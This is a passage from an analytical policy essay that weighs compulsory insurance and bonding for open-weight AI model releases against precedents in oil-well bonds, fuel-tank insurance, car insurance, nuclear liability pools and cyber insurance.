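The bonds also suited the hazard, because every well eventually needs plugging. A firm that walked away without plugging its well could expect to lose its bond, so a $50,000 bond could give it reason to spend up to $50,000 on plugging. A $50,000 bond on the release in the worked example would give the developer reason to spend only $300 on testing, because it would probably get the money back whether or not it ran the tests.

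Even in Texas, the bonds were too small to solve the problem. The state still has roughly 8,300 orphan wells, and in 2024 it spent $34 million of public money plugging a little more than a thousand of them, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025). That is about $34,000 a well, while a company with exactly 100 wells had to post a bond of only $2,500 per well. The federal government now requires larger bonds on the land it leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) puts the minimum at $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, and officials can demand more from operators with a history of violations.

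### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a station will ever earn. In 1988 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each accident.

Station owners protested that private insurance was expensive or unavailable, so many states set up funds to provide the cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up almost identical funds. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

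Private insurers based premiums on risk. One major insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums, in present value, and cost about $3,000 more to buy. A station that had already had a leak paid 10 to 20 per cent more for each tank.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

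| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | State fund with a flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | State fund with a flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve, but if its rate had fallen only by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites, more than a third above the actual figure.

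Unlike the Texas rule, the switch did not push out more operators. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Insurance added perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs. That was rarely enough to close a station, but the insurance gave owners a reason to replace or shut their leakiest tanks sooner. The collective with $200,000, by contrast, could not afford its premium.

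*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) also found that insurance reduced leaks. It estimated that Michigan had about 65 per cent of the leaks it would have had without the switch, according to the R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*. Both papers study the same policy change, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The second paper also argues that compulsory insurance is practical because an official can check a certificate far more easily than the maintenance of every tank. This argument relies on officials knowing where the tanks are, as they did in this case.

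Both groups of states required cover throughout, so the comparison is between insurance priced by risk and cheap cover at a flat price. It supports Shavell's warning about public insurance that ignores risk, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when operators go from no cover to some. The political history is also discouraging, since more than 30 states were still running their own funds in 2011, and EPA (2014) reported that tank owners mostly relied on either insurance or a state fund. A legislature that required cover for open models might face similar pressure to provide it at a flat, subsidised price.

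Sometimes no insurer will sell the required cover. Between 2000 and 2003, some Australian liability premiums doubled within a year and insurers withdrew other policies, threatening community groups and small businesses, according to *Australia's insurance crisis and the inequitable treatment of self-employed midwives*. When Australia later made insurance a condition of registration for health workers, it had to exempt private midwives attending home births because they could not buy insurance.

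### Drivers who took less care

Compulsory insurance can also make people more careless. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 American states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, a period when many of them made car insurance compulsory. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2 per cent. Insured drivers had less to lose from a crash, and their insurers could not see how they drove from day to day.

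The estimate assumes that these laws affected road deaths only by getting more people insured. It would be too high if states tended to pass the laws when their roads were becoming more dangerous for other reasons.

The result is more worrying for developers with moderate wealth than for very poor ones. Insurance weakens care by protecting assets that a person would otherwise lose, and it cannot reduce testing at a collective that already does none. It might still weaken care motivated by guilt, which Deffains and Fluet modelled, because a volunteer might be less careful knowing that an insurer will pay the victims.

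The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimates that about one American driver in seven is uninsured, even though nearly every state requires insurance and cars can be traced by their number plates. Developers who upload models anonymously would be harder to trace.

### Passing the hazard to somebody poorer

An operator can also avoid liability by moving dangerous work into a company with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines industries that exposed workers to substances causing diseases that develop slowly, such as cancer. It estimates that attempts to avoid liability for such hazards increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. The study counted firms rather than injuries, and the number of small firms was also growing for other reasons, so it is better evidence that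 companies respond to liability this way than of how much harm results.

Akey and Appel (2021) measured the harm from limited liability more directly in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In 1998, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling had more effect in parts of the country where courts had previously been tougher on parents. Subsidiaries there increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent relative to others, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more.

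Neither study tests compulsory insurance, but both strengthen the concern that large AI companies would publish risky models through small affiliates. A rule that applied to every release, whoever made it, would be harder to avoid this way.

Bonds have not stopped low-value oil and gas wells from passing to smaller firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed hands in a typical year, and the least valuable tended to go to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had stayed with their owner, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The wells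 produced similar amounts after a sale, so better management by the buyers is unlikely to explain all of the sales.

The surety company may be unable to pay too. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes Indemnity National, which guarantees about 70 per cent of West Virginia's coal-mine clean-up bonds. Stronger insurers left as coal declined, and Indemnity National's premiums grew from $2.9 million in 2013 to $105 million in 2023. When a large mining company it guaranteed laid off its workers in 2020, state regulators decided not to claim the bonds, because doing so would probably have bankrupted Indemnity National.

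The same could happen with AI if one small surety guaranteed dozens of models fine-tuned from Kimi K3. A single newly discovered way to misuse the base model could produce claims on many of the bonds at once, and a regulator might hesitate to collect.

Macey and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remedy is to make firms set aside the full cost of clean-up in advance. Regulators can estimate the cost of plugging a well or restoring a mine much better than anyone can estimate the cost of a model's worst misuse. In the worked example, the full amount would be $1 billion.

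### What nuclear insurers do

Insurers can improve safety by supervising their customers as well as by charging for risk. In Trout's 2025 analysis, cover makes customers less careful, while the insurer's inspections, price discounts and threats to refuse cover make them more careful. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the second effect is larger. Trout argues that this is most likely where liability and the market were previously poor at encouraging care, as they are with judgment-proof firms.

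Trout also expects insurers to help more with accidents that hurt bystanders than with those that hurt customers, who can stop buying an unsafe product. By this reasoning, insurers could make open models a good deal safer. However, nobody can insure against their own deliberate crime. An insurer could influence how a developer tests a model but would have no contract with a criminal who misuses the model.

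Nuclear power is Trout's most encouraging precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large American reactor must carry the maximum available private insurance, which has been $500 million since 2024. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of more than $15 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in the others' safety. Friedman proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI companies.

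One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all of the private liability cover. It regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners recommendations, as Trout's 2024 paper describes. Because it has no competitor, an owner cannot escape its advice by switching to a laxer insurer. A separate mutual, which insures the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

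It is hard to tell how much safer the insurance requirement made nuclear plants. Every American power reactor must carry insurance, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with. The federal regulator also licenses each plant and keeps its own inspectors there. The industry founded its inspection body only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island and 22 years after insurance became compulsory. Fear of another accident, and of how the government would respond, may have mattered more than premiums.

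The United States also has fewer than 100 power reactors, each of which earns enough to pay for detailed inspections. A similar arrangement might work for a handful of frontier AI companies, but it would not suit the two million models on Hugging Face, most of which earn nothing.

### Why cyber insurance has disappointed

Insurance against hacking resembles AI insurance more closely, and its record is worse. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers generally do less to reduce harm than their admirers think. Monitoring costs money and can annoy customers. Safety research is expensive, and an insurer that pays for it cannot easily stop its competitors from using the results.

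For years cyber insurers relied heavily on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves, and they had little evidence about which precautions worked. Attackers change their methods, so records of past losses quickly go out of date. Some insurers became stricter after heavy losses from a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, for example by refusing to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity when staff logged in. An insurer that waited for similar losses before becoming stricter about catastrophic AI models would act too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

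Insurers also lose information when their customers prepare for lawsuits. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down how a breach had happened, in case a court ordered the company to hand over the report. AI developers have a similar reason not to record dangerous test results.

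In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) apply these lessons to AI and doubt that insurers will do much better there. The single specialised insurer that Trout favours would eliminate competition between insurers, but it would still have few loss records.

### From tanks to model weights

Insurance and bonding rules worked most clearly in Texas and Michigan, where they applied to equipment that stayed in one place, operators had to renew their coverage every year, and officials could shut down anyone without it.

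| Activity | What the insurer could check | Loss records | Could officials stop an operator without cover? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas wells | The wells and the firm's record | Extensive | Yes, by refusing a licence | Much better |
| Michigan fuel tanks | Age, material and past leaks | Thousands of leaks | Yes | Better than with flat-price cover |
| Cars | Past crashes, but little daily driving | Extensive | Sometimes | Probably worse |
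| Nuclear plants | The whole plant | Very few accidents | Yes | Unclear |
| Computer security | Mostly customers' own answers | Short and quickly outdated | Cover was usually voluntary | Little clear gain |
| Open-weight release | The exact file, before release | Almost none | Only if they knew of the release | Unknown |

Inspection is the most promising part of the comparison, since an insurer can test a model file more closely than it can examine a steel tank buried under a filling station. But tank insurers know that steel corrodes as it ages, whereas a model that passes every test today may become dangerous when somebody combines it with better tools or draws out an ability that the testers missed.

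The shortage of loss records is a more serious weakness. Michigan's insurers could see which tanks leaked, because leaks were common and owners faced fines of up to $11,000 a day for hiding them. Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, so they paid engineers to study how a plant might fail. AI insurers would have to study models in a similar way, but how models work is much less well understood.

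An annual premium gave tank owners a reason to improve equipment they had already installed. A premium on open weights can encourage improvements only before release. It would influence a group more if the group planned further releases. Marin, for example, might want to keep a good record with its insurer, while an anonymous fine-tuner could start again under a new username.

The comparison is limited mainly by differences in regulators' power to stop uninsured operators. Texas could refuse a licence to a driller without a bond, and wells are hard to hide. The Texas evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how a named lab with staff and donors would respond to such rules, but a poor guide to how someone with a cloud account and a BitTorrent program would. Uninsured drivers are a closer comparison for the second case, though they are easier to detect because they have to use public roads.

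### What data on AI policies would show

Counting disasters would not settle the question. Suppose a law required cover for some releases and exempted others, and that, as in the worked example, testing cut the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent per release to 0.4 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,000 releases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With that many releases, they should expect about 30 disasters among the untested models and 12 among the tested ones, each causing about a billion dollars of harm.

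They would have to measure precautions instead. For each application, an insurer could record the first price it quoted, the tests the developer ran, any changes the developer then made, and the final price. If developers regularly fixed problems to get a lower price, the policies would be working as they did in Michigan. If developers paid the first price and released the model unchanged, insurance would be compensating victims without making anyone safer. Insurers of AI agents could publish such figures now, although their paying customers may behave differently from volunteers.

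A regulator would equally need records of groups that could not get cover, showing whether each one dropped its release, found a sponsor or published anonymously. Texas had similar records of which drillers had left and what had happened to their wells. Fingerprints of the files insurers had tested would help researchers recognise exact copies on hosting sites and in BitTorrent listings, but fine-tuned copies would have different fingerprints.

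A government could make the comparison fairer by phasing in its rule as Texas did. It could assign developers different starting months and compare those already under the rule with those still waiting. But developers might rush to release models before their month arrived, and those models, unlike unbonded wells, would stay outside the rule permanently.
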